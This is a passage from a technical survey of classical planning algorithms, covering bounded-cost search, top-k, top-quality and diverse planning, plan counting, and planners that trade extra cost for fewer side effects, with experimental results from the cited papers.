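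They describe the model's plans as following the optimal cost almost perfectly until the model begins to fail. But by their own totals, it solved about 58 per cent of these tasks and only 21 per cent optimally, which would mean that nearly two thirds of its valid plans cost more than necessary.

These tasks are also unusually easy to solve optimally. Because each goal block is in a different tower, the planner can dig them out one after another, and a short program could do the same without any search. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58 per cent of the tasks, but only 10 per cent optimally, and the cost of its valid plans was typically 25 to 35 per cent above the minimum. They could measure this because they had a formula for the optimal cost. The model does not produce a lower bound on cost, so in a domain without such a formula,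 a user could not tell which of its plans were optimal.

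## Potential search: any plan within a fixed budget

Cost-bounded search is the task of finding any plan whose cost is at most a fixed budget C, with as little search as possible. *Potential Search* (Stern, Puzis and Felner, 2011) gives the example of a customer who asks an online travel agency for a flight that arrives in time for a meeting. The cost is the arrival time. The customer doesn't mind if an earlier flight exists, and the agency wants to answer quickly.

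The algorithms in the earlier sections can find a plan within the budget C, but not very well. An optimal planner can find an optimal plan and compare its cost with C, but this may take far more work than finding any plan within the budget. The right factor w for weighted A\* depends on C\*, which the user doesn't know. With a budget of 120, w can be as high as 1.2 if C\* is 100, or 2 if C\* is 60. An anytime planner such as LAMA can stop at its first plan within the budget, but it may spend a long time on plans that cost too much. None of these methods uses the budget to choose which state to expand next.

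### From pruning to potential

The simplest way to use the budget C is to prune every path whose g + h exceeds it. If h is admissible, this never discards a plan that fits the budget.

Pruning does not help choose among the remaining states. Stern and colleagues describe a search with a budget of 120 and two open states. State a has g = 100 and h = 3, and state b has g = 10 and h = 90. A\* would expand b, because its g + h is 100 and a's is 103. But a seems to be almost at the goal, with 20 left in the budget for an estimated remaining cost of 3. State b has 110 left for an estimated 90, so if the true cost is a quarter higher than the estimate, no plan through b fits the budget.

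Potential search expands the state with the highest *potential*, which is the probability that g + h\* is at most C. The search can't calculate this probability without knowing how wrong h tends to be. It can still put the states in the right order if the error scales with h. Suppose that h\* = h·X, where X is a random factor, independent for each state but with the same distribution for all of them. Then

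Pr(g + h·X ≤ C) = Pr(X ≤ (C − g)/h).

A larger (C − g)/h can't make this probability smaller, whatever the distribution of X. The search therefore expands the state with the largest ratio of remaining budget to estimated remaining cost. In the example, the ratio is 20/3, or about 6.7, for a and 110/90, or about 1.2, for b, so the search expands a. With a budget of 103, the ratios would be 1 and about 1.03, and the search would expand b.

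The assumption suits road maps, where a longer straight-line distance leaves room for more obstacles. If errors are instead about the same size for all values of h, so that h\* = h + X, the same steps give Pr(X ≤ C − g − h). The state with the lowest g + h then has the highest potential, so A\* already expands states in the right order. To see which model fits the 15-puzzle, Stern and colleagues solved 50 instances optimally and compared h with h\* in the 2,507 states along the solutions. The best-fitting line was h\* = 1.34h − 2.47, close enough to proportional for them to use the ratio.

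On the four-state graph, where the route through B costs 8 and the route through A costs 6, the budget decides which plan the search returns. The brackets show (C − g)/h, which is infinite for a goal state within the budget:

| Step | C = 9 | C = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expand S; open list: B (5), A (2) | expand S; open list: B (3), A (1.33) |
| 2 | expand B; open list: G (∞), A (2) | expand B; discard G, because its g is 8; open list: A (1.33) |
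| 3 | take G; return S–B–G, cost 8 | expand A; open list: G (∞) |
| 4 | | take G; return S–A–G, cost 6 |

The second run returns the lowest-cost plan only because no other plan fits the budget. If a plan of cost 7 existed, the search could have returned that instead.

### Comparison with a chosen weight

Stern and colleagues tested potential search on 75 instances of the 15-puzzle, with budgets set to multiples of C\*. They compared it with optimistic search, which they changed to prune with the budget and stop at the first plan that fits. The table shows average expansions:

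| Budget | Potential search | Optimistic, w = 1.5 | Optimistic, w = 3 | Optimistic, w = C/C\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C\* | 2,048,601 | 881,563 | 2,162,069 | 4,538,762 |
| 1.2 × C\* | 78,949 | 108,557 | 631,379 | 833,784 |
| 1.5 × C\* | 18,394 | 108,557 | 20,199 | 108,557 |
| 1.9 × C\* | 10,559 | 108,557 | 10,834 | 43,345 |

Each fixed weight works well only for some budgets. With w = 1.5, the first plan already fits a budget of 1.2 × C\*, so a larger budget saves no search effort. The last column shows the results when w is set to the exact ratio of the budget to C\*, which the user would not normally know. This does worse than potential search in every row, because weighted searches usually return plans that cost much less than w allows, and so do more work than the budget requires.

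Potential search was not the fastest for tight budgets. When the budget equalled C\*, optimistic search with w = 1.5 needed fewer than half as many expansions. But users who don't know C\* can't tell that the budget is tight, so they can't know that 1.5 is a good choice.

Potential search also works as an anytime algorithm if, like LAMA, it looks for a lower-cost plan after each one it finds, with the budget set just below the last plan's cost.

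### Taking effort into account

A state with high potential may still be far from the goal. Thayer, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Faster Bounded-Cost Search Using Inadmissible Estimates*, give the example of a state with a potential of 0.89 that is one action from the goal and another with a potential of 0.90 that is ten actions away. Potential search expands the second, although the first would almost certainly lead to a plan sooner.

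Even perfect estimates don't solve this problem. In another of their examples, one route to the goal has seven steps of cost 1 and another has two steps of cost 10. Both fit a budget of 20. After the first step, the ratio is 19/6 ≈ 3.2 on the long route and 10/10 = 1 on the short one, so potential search follows the long route. Raising the budget doesn't change its choice.

Their algorithm BEES adapts explicit estimation search to a budget. It considers the states whose g + ĥ is at most C, where ĥ is again a best guess at the remaining cost, and expands the one with the fewest estimated steps left. If no state seems to fit the budget, it expands the one with the lowest g + h. It still uses the admissible h for pruning.

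On the ordinary 15-puzzle, where every move costs 1, BEES and potential search generated about the same number of states. When moving tile n costs 1/n, BEES was more than 10,000 times faster for many budgets. In that version, h is not close to proportional to h\*, so the assumption behind the ratio also fails.

Haslum (2013), in *Heuristics for Bounded-Cost Search*, argues that the heuristics estimate the wrong quantity. In the parcel task with a budget of 7, the plan with the fewest actions uses the direct road and has a cost of 8. Even a perfect estimate of the number of actions would therefore guide the search towards a plan that exceeds the budget. An estimate of the lowest cost is also unsuitable, because it guides the search towards a lowest-cost plan when many other plans may also fit the budget.

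Haslum's heuristics look for the shortest plan that costs no more than the remaining budget, C − g. Like the FF heuristic, they plan for an easier version of the task. In the simplest variant, the heuristic first looks for a short plan. If that plan costs more than C − g, it looks for a low-cost one instead. After the van has loaded the parcel, 6 units of the budget remain. Driving directly and unloading would cost 7, so the heuristic switches to the route over the bridge, which costs 6 including unloading. If the low-cost plan also exceeds the budget, the heuristic multiplies its estimate by 10. This moves the state towards the back of the open list but doesn't discard it, because the heuristic may have missed a lower-cost plan.

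Haslum tested these ideas on tasks from the 2008 and 2011 competitions. In the first set, each budget was 1 less than the cost of the second-best plan that any entrant had found. In the second, it was 1 less than the cost of the best plan found, so a plan within the budget may not have existed. All the searches used the admissible LM-cut heuristic to prune states.

| Search | Solved, first set (392 tasks) | Solved, second set (286 tasks) |
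|---|---|---|
| Greedy, FF heuristic counting actions | 190 | 54 |
| Greedy, Haslum's heuristic with penalty | 200 | 57 |
| BEES | 151 | 31 |
| Potential search with ĥ | 128 | 19 |

The new heuristic helped only a little, and ordinary greedy search with pruning easily beat the specialised algorithms. Only the greedy searches used preferred actions, but greedy search solved just 15 per cent fewer tasks without them. Haslum suggests that the specialised algorithms also did worse because they rely on assumptions about estimation errors that don't hold for planning heuristics. Using the budget to guide a search, not only to prune it, remained an open challenge.

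### Weighing effort against the chance of success

BEES treats a state that seems barely within the budget the same as one that seems far below it. XES, the algorithm in Fickert, Gu and Ruml's *Bounded-cost Search Using Estimates of Uncertainty* (2021), takes this difference into account. For each state, it estimates T, the effort of searching below that state, and p, the probability that this search finds a plan within the budget. It then expands the state with the lowest T/p.

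They derive this rule from a simplified model in which the search explores one region at a time, success in one region is independent of success in another, and the search gives up on a region after spending T there. Suppose it has to choose between regions n and m. If it starts with n, it spends T(n) and then, with probability 1 − p(n), also T(m). Starting with n is better when

T(n) + (1 − p(n))·T(m) < T(m) + (1 − p(m))·T(n).

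Cancelling equal terms reduces this to T(n)/p(n) < T(m)/p(m). Simon and Kadane's treasure hunter uses the same rule to choose where to dig first. For the two states in Thayer and colleagues' first example, T/p is 1/0.89 = 1.1 and 10/0.90 = 11.1, so XES expands the nearer one first.

To estimate p, XES centers a bell curve on g + ĥ and measures the share at or below C. The curve is wider when ĥ and h are further apart. XES uses the estimated number of steps left as T.

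On 180 tasks from the 2018 competition's cost-bounded track, XES solved 66, BEES 60, potential search 52 and greedy search with pruning 45. On 2,147 tasks from older competitions, with the budget set to the cost of the best known plan, XES solved 1,550 and greedy search 1,098.

These results reverse Haslum's ranking of BEES and greedy search, which may be due to differences in setup. Fickert and colleagues gave every algorithm preferred actions and corrected the estimates for errors observed during the search. Their greedy search also pruned only states whose g exceeded the budget, whereas Haslum's could discard many more with LM-cut.

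### Turning the budget back into a factor

Potential search can also find a plan whose cost is at most w times the optimal cost. *Dynamic Potential Search* (Gilon, Felner and Stern, 2016) replaces the fixed budget with w·f<sub>min</sub>, where f<sub>min</sub> is the lowest f on the open list. The search expands the state with the largest (w·f<sub>min</sub> − g)/h, and the budget grows as f<sub>min</sub> rises.

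For the state whose f equals f<sub>min</sub>, the ratio is w + (w − 1)·g/h, which is at least 1. The state with the largest ratio must therefore also have a ratio of at least 1, so its g + h is at most w·f<sub>min</sub>. This makes the algorithm a form of focal search, and any plan it returns is guaranteed to cost at most w × C\*.

On the four-state graph with w = 1.5, the budget starts at 7.5. The search expands S and then B, which raises f<sub>min</sub> to 6 and the budget to 9. It then accepts the plan of cost 8, whereas weighted A\* with the same w goes on to expand A.

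On stacks of 101 pancakes with w = 1.11, dynamic potential search averaged 912 expansions, compared with 27,612 for weighted A\* and 26,688 for explicit estimation search. It did very badly on a version of the 15-puzzle in which moving tile n costs 1/n. Gilon, Felner and Stern (2017), in *Dynamic Potential Search on Weighted Graphs*, largely fixed this by counting steps instead of costs in the ratio, while still using costs for the guarantee. Counting steps was less useful where the cost heuristic was accurate.

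In experiments by Vu and colleagues, dynamic potential search solved 65.4 per cent of the 15-puzzle runs, far more than ordinary focal search. Adding their coin toss raised this to 77.7 per cent.

### The 2018 cost-bounded track

The planning competition ran a fixed-budget track in 2018. Coles and colleagues explain that the budget determines what such a track measures. If the budget is very loose, any plan qualifies, as in the agile track. If it equals C\*, a planner must find an optimal plan but needn't prove it is optimal. The organisers chose two tight budgets for each task and counted the plans found. Most entrants were versions of planners from the optimal or agile track, changed to return only plans within the budget.

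| Planner | Type | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Soup | satisficing portfolio | 87 |
| Remix | satisficing portfolio | 86 |
| Saarplan | satisficing | 73 |
| LAMA 2011 | satisficing | 62 |
| Complementary2 | optimal | 61 |

Complementary2 had come within two tasks of winning the optimal track, but here it solved slightly fewer tasks than a satisficing planner from 2011. The organisers concluded that satisficing techniques were generally stronger, even when the budget equalled C\*.

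This is because a planner with a budget does not have to prove that its plan is optimal. In the Gripper task with 16 balls, a cheapest plan costs 47. With a budget of 47 and a heuristic that is off by 1, every state on an optimal plan has a ratio above 1, and the ratio rises towards the goal. All other states have a ratio of at most 1. Potential search therefore goes straight to the goal and returns the plan, without the 5 million expansions that A\* needs for its proof. An optimal planner that keeps its usual search order still does this extra work, although the task does not require it.

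Coles and colleagues also saw a lot of room for algorithms designed for budgets. XES is one such algorithm. It solved 66 tasks, but that does not show that it would have won the competition, where Stone Soup solved 87 and the organisers counted two versions of one domain as a single domain. However, Stone Soup combines many searches, while XES is a single search, and the two ran on different computers.

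### When no plan fits

If the budget C is below C\*, the planner has to prove that no plan fits. Thayer and colleagues point out that every algorithm must then expand all states it can reach with g + h of at most C, since any of them might lead to a plan within the budget. A better order of expansion can't shrink this set, so it helps only by avoiding repeated expansions of the same state.

On the four-state graph with C = 5, the search expands S and discards A, because its g + h is 6. It then expands B and discards G, because its g is 8. The open list is now empty, so the search returns that no plan costs 5 or less. In the Gripper task, if the budget is lowered from 47 to 46, the search must expand the same states that A\* expands to prove that 47 is optimal.

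Budgets far below C\* are easier to rule out than those just below it, because pruning takes effect sooner. In Thayer and colleagues' experiments, running times were short for these low budgets, peaked near C\* and fell again as plans within the budget became easy to find. A user who sets a budget slightly too low therefore waits the longest. If the planner runs out of time or memory before finding a plan or ruling one out, the user can't tell whether to search for longer or raise the budget.

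## Planners that return several good plans

Users may want several plans when the cost function leaves out some of their preferences. In an example from *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022), a drone has to visit two places, and a planner that returns one plan for each order lets the user choose between them.

Sometimes a single plan is not enough. In plan recognition, a program is given some of a person's actions and searches for plans that would explain them. The optimal plan may be the wrong explanation. In risk management, a plan can represent a chain of events that would harm a company, and the company wants to prepare for more than one such chain.

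### The k cheapest plans, or all plans up to a limit

*Top-k planning* asks for k plans such that no plan outside the set is cheaper than a plan in it. If the task has fewer than k plans, the planner must return them all. With k = 1, this is optimal planning. *Top-quality planning* asks for every plan up to a cost limit, which experimenters usually set to a multiple of C\*. On the four-state graph, these requests have the following answers:

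| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| The cheapest plan (k = 1) | S–A–G, cost 6 |
| The 2 cheapest plans | S–A–G, cost 6, and S–B–G, cost 8 |
| The 3 cheapest plans | the same two, with a proof that there is no third |
| All plans up to 1.2 × C\* = 7.2 | S–A–G |
| All plans up to 1.5 × C\* = 9 | S–A–G and S–B–G |

Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2020) introduced the second kind of request in *Top-Quality Planning* because they found the number k artificial. Users of top-k planners often set k very high to make sure that the set includes enough interesting plans. With a cost limit, users specify directly which plans are acceptable.

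The limit works like the budget in cost-bounded search, except that the planner must return every plan within it, not just one. A looser limit makes the task harder, unlike in cost-bounded search, because there are more plans to find.

*Symbolic Top-k Planning* (Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2020) proves that deciding whether a task has at least k plans of limited length is in general PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as for a single plan. If the length limit is polynomial in the size of the task, deciding whether one such plan exists is NP-complete, but deciding whether k exist is PP-hard. PP-hard means at least as hard as deciding whether most of a program's possible runs succeed, which is very likely much harder than finding one successful run.

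### Three ways to find the cheapest plans

The simplest method runs an ordinary optimal planner repeatedly. In *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*, Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018) find an optimal plan, rewrite the task so that this plan is no longer a solution, and repeat. An extra variable in the rewritten task records whether the new plan has departed from the old one, and the goal requires that it has. Each action in the old plan gets separate copies for following that plan, for leaving it, and for use after leaving it.

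On the four-state graph, the first round returns S–A–G. In the second round, a plan has to leave this route, so the planner returns S–B–G. The third round's task has no plan, which proves that there were only two. For any task, each round returns the lowest-cost plan not yet found, so no plan outside the set can cost less than one inside it.

Thousands of rounds would take too long, so the method also derives plans from each one it finds, by reordering actions and by swapping interchangeable objects. In the Gripper task with four balls, the robot can pick up each pair of balls in either order and put them down in either order. Reordering therefore turns one plan of 11 actions into 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 plans. Swapping balls and hands as well gives all 4! × 4<sup>2</sup> = 384 shortest plans.

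The second method, K\*, alternates between A\* and an algorithm that David Eppstein published in 1998 for listing the shortest paths in a graph. While A\* searches, it keeps a tree with the cheapest known path to each state. Any step from u to v that is not in the tree is a possible detour, and its extra cost is

δ = g(u) + (cost of the step) − g(v).

The cost of any plan is C\* plus the extra costs of its detours. On the four-state graph, the tree contains S–A–G and S–B, so the only detour is the step from B to G. Its extra cost is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the plan through B costs 6 + 2 = 8. A\* already expanded B while finding the cheapest plan, so finding the second plan requires no further expansions.

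Eppstein's algorithm lists combinations of detours in order of total cost, but A\* may not yet have found some of the lower-cost ones. K\* therefore returns a plan only if its cost is no higher than the lowest f value on the open list. Otherwise, it resumes the A\* search.

The early K\* planners did poorly. In *On K\* Search for Top-k Planning*, Lee, Katz and Sohrabi (2023) blame this largely on how people had adapted the algorithm to planning. K\* needs a single goal state, so earlier versions added an artificial final action to the task, which made the heuristics less accurate. Lee and colleagues compute the heuristic on the original task instead. They also made K\* work with inconsistent heuristics, including LM-cut.

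Speck and colleagues' method, SYM-K, uses symbolic search, which handles whole sets of states at once and often reaches the goal by several routes simultaneously. Ordinary symbolic planners reconstruct only one of these plans. SYM-K reconstructs them all, then continues to higher-cost plans. It also keeps states that it has reached before, because a higher-cost path to the same state can be part of another plan.

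All three methods guarantee the k cheapest plans, or all plans if there are fewer. The table shows how many tasks they solved within 30 minutes. The first three columns come from Speck and colleagues, who used 2,242 tasks, and the last from Lee and colleagues, who used 1,827 and allowed more memory:

| Method | 1 plan | 100 plans | 10,000 plans | 1,000 plans (later test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding and replanning | 1,280 | 1,020 | 503 | 633 |
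| Symbolic search | 1,293 | 1,282 | 1,232 | 892 |
| New K\* with LM-cut | – | – | – | 921 |

For both the new K\* and symbolic search, finding the first plan takes most of the effort. K\* solved only 13 fewer tasks when it had to return 1,000 plans instead of one. Its lead over symbolic search depends on the domain, and symbolic search solved more tasks in 28 of the 65 domains.

### Reorderings, loops and useless actions

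Many of these plans are of little use. Speck and colleagues illustrate SYM-K with a robot that has to carry one ball through a one-way door. The optimal plan has three actions: pick up the ball, move and drop it. The next two best plans have five, because the robot picks up and drops the ball one extra time, either before or after moving.

If some actions cost nothing, a task can have infinitely many optimal plans. In Elevators, for example, a passenger can step in and out for free any number of times. When Speck and colleagues asked for 10,000 plans for one task, the shortest had 14 actions and the longest had 20,012, though both cost 42.

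Reorderings are usually the largest group. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea describe a delivery task with four parcels, three trucks and a plane that has 6,602,112 optimal plans, each with 20 actions. Half are reorderings of one plan, and the other half are reorderings of a plan that uses a different truck for the same job. A top-k planner has to list all 6.6 million before it can return a suboptimal plan.

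Their remedy is to treat plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times. An *unordered* top-quality planner needs to return only one plan from each group of equivalent plans. Counted this way, the delivery task has two optimal plans.

To find them, the planner again forbids each plan it finds and replans, but the rewritten task counts actions instead of tracking their order. A new plan must contain an action that the old plan lacks, or use one more often. In the parcel task, a planner that has found the route over the bridge can still return the direct road, which uses a different driving action. The rule also forbids plans that contain only some of the old plan's actions. No plans are missed this way if the optimal planner always returns the shortest of the lowest-cost plans, because it would have found those smaller plans earlier.

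Katz and colleagues compared this planner with a top-k planner that could return up to a million plans. They tested both on 1,797 competition tasks, and counted a task as solved only if the planner proved that it had found every plan within the limit:

| Cost limit | Top-k planner | Unordered top-quality planner |
|---|---|---|
| C\* | 282 | 398 |
| 1.05 × C\* | 254 | 353 |
| 1.1 × C\* | 199 | 292 |
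| 1.2 × C\* | 124 | 209 |

In 210 tasks, the top-k planner returned a million plans that were all optimal. In Gripper, the number of shortest plans grows quickly, from 384 for four balls to 46,080 for six and about 10 million for eight. At the tightest limit, the top-k planner solved two Gripper tasks and the unordered planner solved four. The unordered planner distinguishes these plans only by which hand carries each ball, so eight balls have 70 different shortest plans. Most users would want only one of these, since the two hands are interchangeable.

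The rule also keeps plans with useless actions, since adding an action makes a plan different. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) brings several stricter versions under one definition. A *subset* version can leave out a plan if another plan consists of only some of its actions, which always gives a finite set. A *loopless* version considers only plans that never return to an earlier state. Either version would leave only the three-action plan in the example with the one-way door.

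Any such rule is a guess about what users don't care about. A driver may want the fragile parcel loaded last, and a planner that ignores order might return only the plan that loads it first. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) therefore studies a version between plain and unordered planning that preserves only some orders.

### Measuring how different plans are

A user who wants real alternatives can ask for *diverse* plans, which differ from each other by some measure of distance. Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, use three such measures, each between 0 and 1:

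- *Stability* compares actions. The distance is 1 minus the number of actions the plans share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- *State distance* compares the situations that the two plans pass through, step by step.
- *Uniqueness* is 0 if the plans have the same actions or one plan's actions are a subset of the other's, and 1 otherwise.

In the parcel task, the direct plan and the plan over the bridge share two actions, loading and unloading. The two plans contain five different actions in total, so their stability distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Their state distance is about 0.58 and their uniqueness is 1. If two plans differ only in the order of their actions, their stability distance and uniqueness are both 0, but their state distance can be above 0.

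A planner can score a set of plans by the average or the smallest distance between pairs of plans. The average can be high even when two plans are nearly identical, if the others are far apart. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) argues against adding up distances at all. It gives an example with two sets of three plans for a rover, where one set contains three kinds of behaviour and the other only two, but the summed distances don't show that the first is more diverse. The paper proposes counting the different behaviours instead, which requires someone to first define which features of a plan matter.

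Diversity also conflicts with cost. Suppose the van on the bridge route returns to the depot once and then sets out again. If the road back also costs 2, the plan's cost rises from 7 to 11. Its distance from the direct plan rises too, from 0.6 to 0.67, because driving back is another action that the direct plan lacks. A planner that only maximizes diversity would choose the plan with the pointless trip.

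Katz and Sohrabi classify requests by what the user requires of cost and diversity. For each, the user can require the optimum, set a limit or require nothing. If the user requires nothing of either, any k plans will do, and most earlier diverse planners solve this version. Those planners usually rely on a heuristic modified to avoid plans like those already found. Katz and Sohrabi instead run an unmodified, fast satisficing planner repeatedly, changing the task to forbid the plans already found. They then pick a diverse subset, starting with the two plans that differ most and repeatedly adding the plan that increases diversity most.

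This method found 10 plans for 1,113 of 1,276 tasks, while the best earlier planner did so for 430. But an older planner called DLAMA produced slightly more varied sets of five plans, with an average stability distance of 0.69 on the 178 tasks it solved, compared with 0.64 for the new method on the 1,143 tasks it solved.

Picking plans after the search works less well if the user wants many plans that are far apart. Katz and Sohrabi stopped the search after 2,000 plans and then looked for 1,000 that were all at least 0.5 apart. They succeeded on 3 tasks, while LPG-d, which considers distance during the search, succeeded on 234.

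### Limiting cost and similarity together

Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2022), in *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning*, guarantee both the quality and the diversity of the plans. An unordered top-quality planner first finds all plans up to the cost limit, and a second program then looks for k of them that are far enough apart.

The second step is hard even when all the plans are already listed. If each plan is a point, and a line connects any two plans that are far enough apart, the task is to find k points that are all connected to each other. This is the clique problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Katz and colleagues write it as an integer program, with a variable x<sub>p</sub> for each plan p that is 1 if the plan is in the set and 0 if not. For any two plans p and q that are too similar, x<sub>p</sub> + x<sub>q</sub> can be at most 1, so the set can't include both.

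A user may also want the most diverse set within the cost limit. The program then maximizes a further variable D, under the condition that

D + x<sub>p</sub> + x<sub>q</sub> ≤ distance(p, q) + 2

for every pair. If both plans are in the set, D can't exceed their distance. If either is missing, the condition has no effect, because no distance is greater than 1. The highest possible D is therefore the smallest distance in the best set.

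The table shows results for five plans with distances of at least 0.15, on 1,192 tasks whose C\* was known. A task also counts as solved if the planner proves that no such set exists. The first two planners are from 2016, by Satya Gautam Vadlamudi and Subbarao Kambhampati:

| Cost limit | Branch and bound (2016) | A\*-based (2016) | New, with forbidding | New, with symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
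| C\* | 453 | 449 | 594 | 631 |
| 1.05 × C\* | 452 | 433 | 582 | 603 |
| 1.1 × C\* | 484 | 424 | 573 | 574 |
| 1.2 × C\* | 548 | 411 | 564 | 548 |

The new planners solve fewer tasks as the limit gets looser, because they must process more plans before they choose. Branch and bound improves, since it can stop as soon as it has five suitable plans and doesn't have to find plans in order of cost.

The simple method of adding one plan at a time often does as well as the exact method. With symbolic search and only optimal plans allowed, it found a set with the best possible diversity in 106 of 176 tasks. It never took more than 1.2 seconds to choose the plans, while the exact method's integer program sometimes took almost half an hour. The exact method also needs the complete list of plans within the limit, so it solved 379 tasks in this setting, while the simple method solved 702.

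### Leaving the choice to a person

IBM built a system of this kind for risk management. Experts describe how one event can lead to another, and users select observations from news and social media. The planner looks for chains of events that would explain the observations and lead to consequences for the business. Its top-k plans are too numerous and too similar to read one by one, so the system groups them into clusters and summarizes each cluster as a scenario. Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues had already clustered plans in *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation* (2016), using one plan to represent each cluster.

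Scenario planning by hand typically involves dozens of experts and hundreds to thousands of hours of work. *An AI Planning Solution to Scenario Generation for Enterprise Risk Management* (Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues, 2018) reports on a pilot of the system within IBM and the resulting feedback. According to *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor*, the prototype later became a cloud product that can build its models from books, reports and articles. *Polyscene* (2026) also treats scenario planning as diverse planning, where each plan is a narrative. The task is to find at most k plans within a cost limit that are either as diverse as possible or diverse enough.

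A program can also make the final choice. *Extended Tree Search for Robot Task and Motion Planning* (2021) uses top-k plans as outlines for a robot, which still has to work out the exact movements. A highly ranked outline may be physically impossible, so it helps to have others.

When a person chooses, a good set is one that is likely to contain the plan they would prefer. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) works out what this means for different amounts of knowledge about the user. If the planner knows nothing, it can only offer plans that differ. If it knows which features matter but not how much, it can do better. Suppose that a traveller cares about time and money, and the planner has found four trips:

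| Trip | Hours | Price | Best choice if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $100 | more than $16.67 |
| 2 | 5 | $50 | $6 to $16.67 |
| 3 | 8 | $45 | never |
| 4 | 10 | $20 | less than $6 |

No other trip is both faster and cheaper than trip 3. Still, trip 2 is better if an hour is worth more than $1.67, and trip 4 is better if an hour is worth less than $12.50, so at least one of them always beats trip 3. The planner can therefore leave out trip 3 without knowing the value of the traveller's time, provided the traveller weighs hours and dollars at a constant rate. But someone with a strict budget of $45 and a deadline in nine hours would want trip 3.

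The comparisons of top-k, top-quality and diverse planners described above measured how many tasks each planner solved, the cost of its plans and how much the plans differed. They had no human participants, so a high score doesn't show that people make better choices when given five plans than when given only the lowest-cost one.

### Counting plans without listing them

A list of plans isn't useful when trillions are acceptable. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) presents Planalyst, a tool for answering questions about all plans up to a certain length without listing them. It translates the task into a logical formula in which each solution corresponds to exactly one plan, then converts the formula into a structure that makes counting easy. The tool multiplies the counts of independent parts of the formula and adds the counts of mutually exclusive alternatives.

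The 384 shortest Gripper plans show why this can be much faster than listing. The robot can pick up the first two balls in 24 ways, put them down in 2, pick up the other two in 4 and put them down in 2. A program can multiply these four small counts to get 384 instead of listing every plan. In the paper's experiments, Planalyst compared well with the best top-quality planners at counting plans, especially when there were very many.

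The tool can also count the plans that use a particular action. If an action appears in almost every plan, a user who rules it out has few plans left. Counting is hard (#P-complete for plans of polynomial length), but some useful questions don't require it, such as whether an action appears in some plans but not all, which makes it a choice for the user. The paper calls such actions *facets* and shows that reasoning about them is only NP-complete, as hard as finding a single plan of limited length. In the parcel task, driving to the bridge is a facet, but loading the parcel at the depot is not, because every plan includes it. A user could narrow down a huge set of plans by requiring or ruling out one facet at a time.

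## Planners that accept extra cost to avoid side effects

A lowest-cost plan can still do damage if neither the goal nor the costs take the damage into account. A robot crossing a room may knock over a vase because the shortest path leads through it. Some researchers therefore let planners accept a costlier plan to reduce damage, rather than to speed up the search or provide a choice between plans, as in the earlier sections.

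### What counts as a side effect

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal does not specify. The simplest way to measure side effects is to count the facts that have changed. In the parcel task, the plan over the bridge has three: the van is at the house, the van is no longer at the depot, and the parcel is no longer at the depot. The last is unavoidable. Driving the van back after unloading removes the other two, but raises the plan's cost from 7 to 12 if the roads cost the same in both directions.

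This count treats a broken vase and a moved van alike. Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is harmful often depends on who else is affected, so they also consider agents who will act in the same place afterwards. They define two kinds of harm to these agents:

- A *goal side effect* occurs if another agent could reach some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs if another agent's particular way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if a different way would.

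In their main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to get to a tree or to some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck's direct route blocks all three goals. But the truck can clean as many as three cells, and a plan that cleans the right ones blocks only one goal. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but by a different path.

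The planner minimizes the total weight of the goals its plan blocks. If each weight is the probability that the next agent will pursue that goal, the best plan is the one least likely to block that agent's goal.

### Turning side effects into costs

An ordinary optimal planner can solve these problems once the task has new actions and costs. For the version that counts changed facts, the conversion works as follows:

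1. Set the cost of every original action to 0.
2. Add an action called "end", which requires the original goal and rules out any further original actions.
3. For each fact outside the goal, add two bookkeeping actions. One is free and requires the fact to be as it was at the start. The other costs 1 and requires it to have changed.
4. Make it the new goal to have performed one of the two for every such fact.

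The lowest-cost plan for the new task has the fewest side effects. To count blocked goals instead, the new task saves a copy of the plan's final state. The planner then looks for a way for each other agent to reach its goal from that state, restoring the copy between attempts. Each goal that an agent cannot reach adds a penalty to the plan's cost.

Klassen and colleagues tested the conversions on the wildlife problem and nine small problems adapted from competition domains. These are the totals for the ten problems, which had 27 goals and 52 plans of other agents to protect:

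| What the planner minimized | Changed facts | Plans broken | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the usual | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken plans | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Counting changed facts did little to protect the other agents. In the wildlife problem, it reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, and in one other problem it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Avoiding side effects also took much more computation. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while the converted tasks took between 5 and 97 seconds, not including conversion time.

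Because the original actions have zero cost in the converted task, the planner will add any amount of driving to avoid one more side effect. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original costs and adds a penalty ω for each fact that differs between the initial and final states. In one satellite task, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 facts. With ω = 1,000, the planner found a plan that had a cost of 12 and changed 3 facts.

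The exact method is slow. With ω = 1, it solved 123 of 1,847 competition tasks, while the same planner solved 948 of the original tasks. A simpler method, which solved 893, penalizes each action for the facts it changes from their initial values. It never removes this penalty, so a plan in which a van drives away and comes back is still penalized for the van's leaving.

Most tasks offered little room to reduce side effects. Even with the exact method and the highest penalty, only 37 per cent of the plans changed fewer facts than the ordinary lowest-cost plan.

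### A slack on the assigned task

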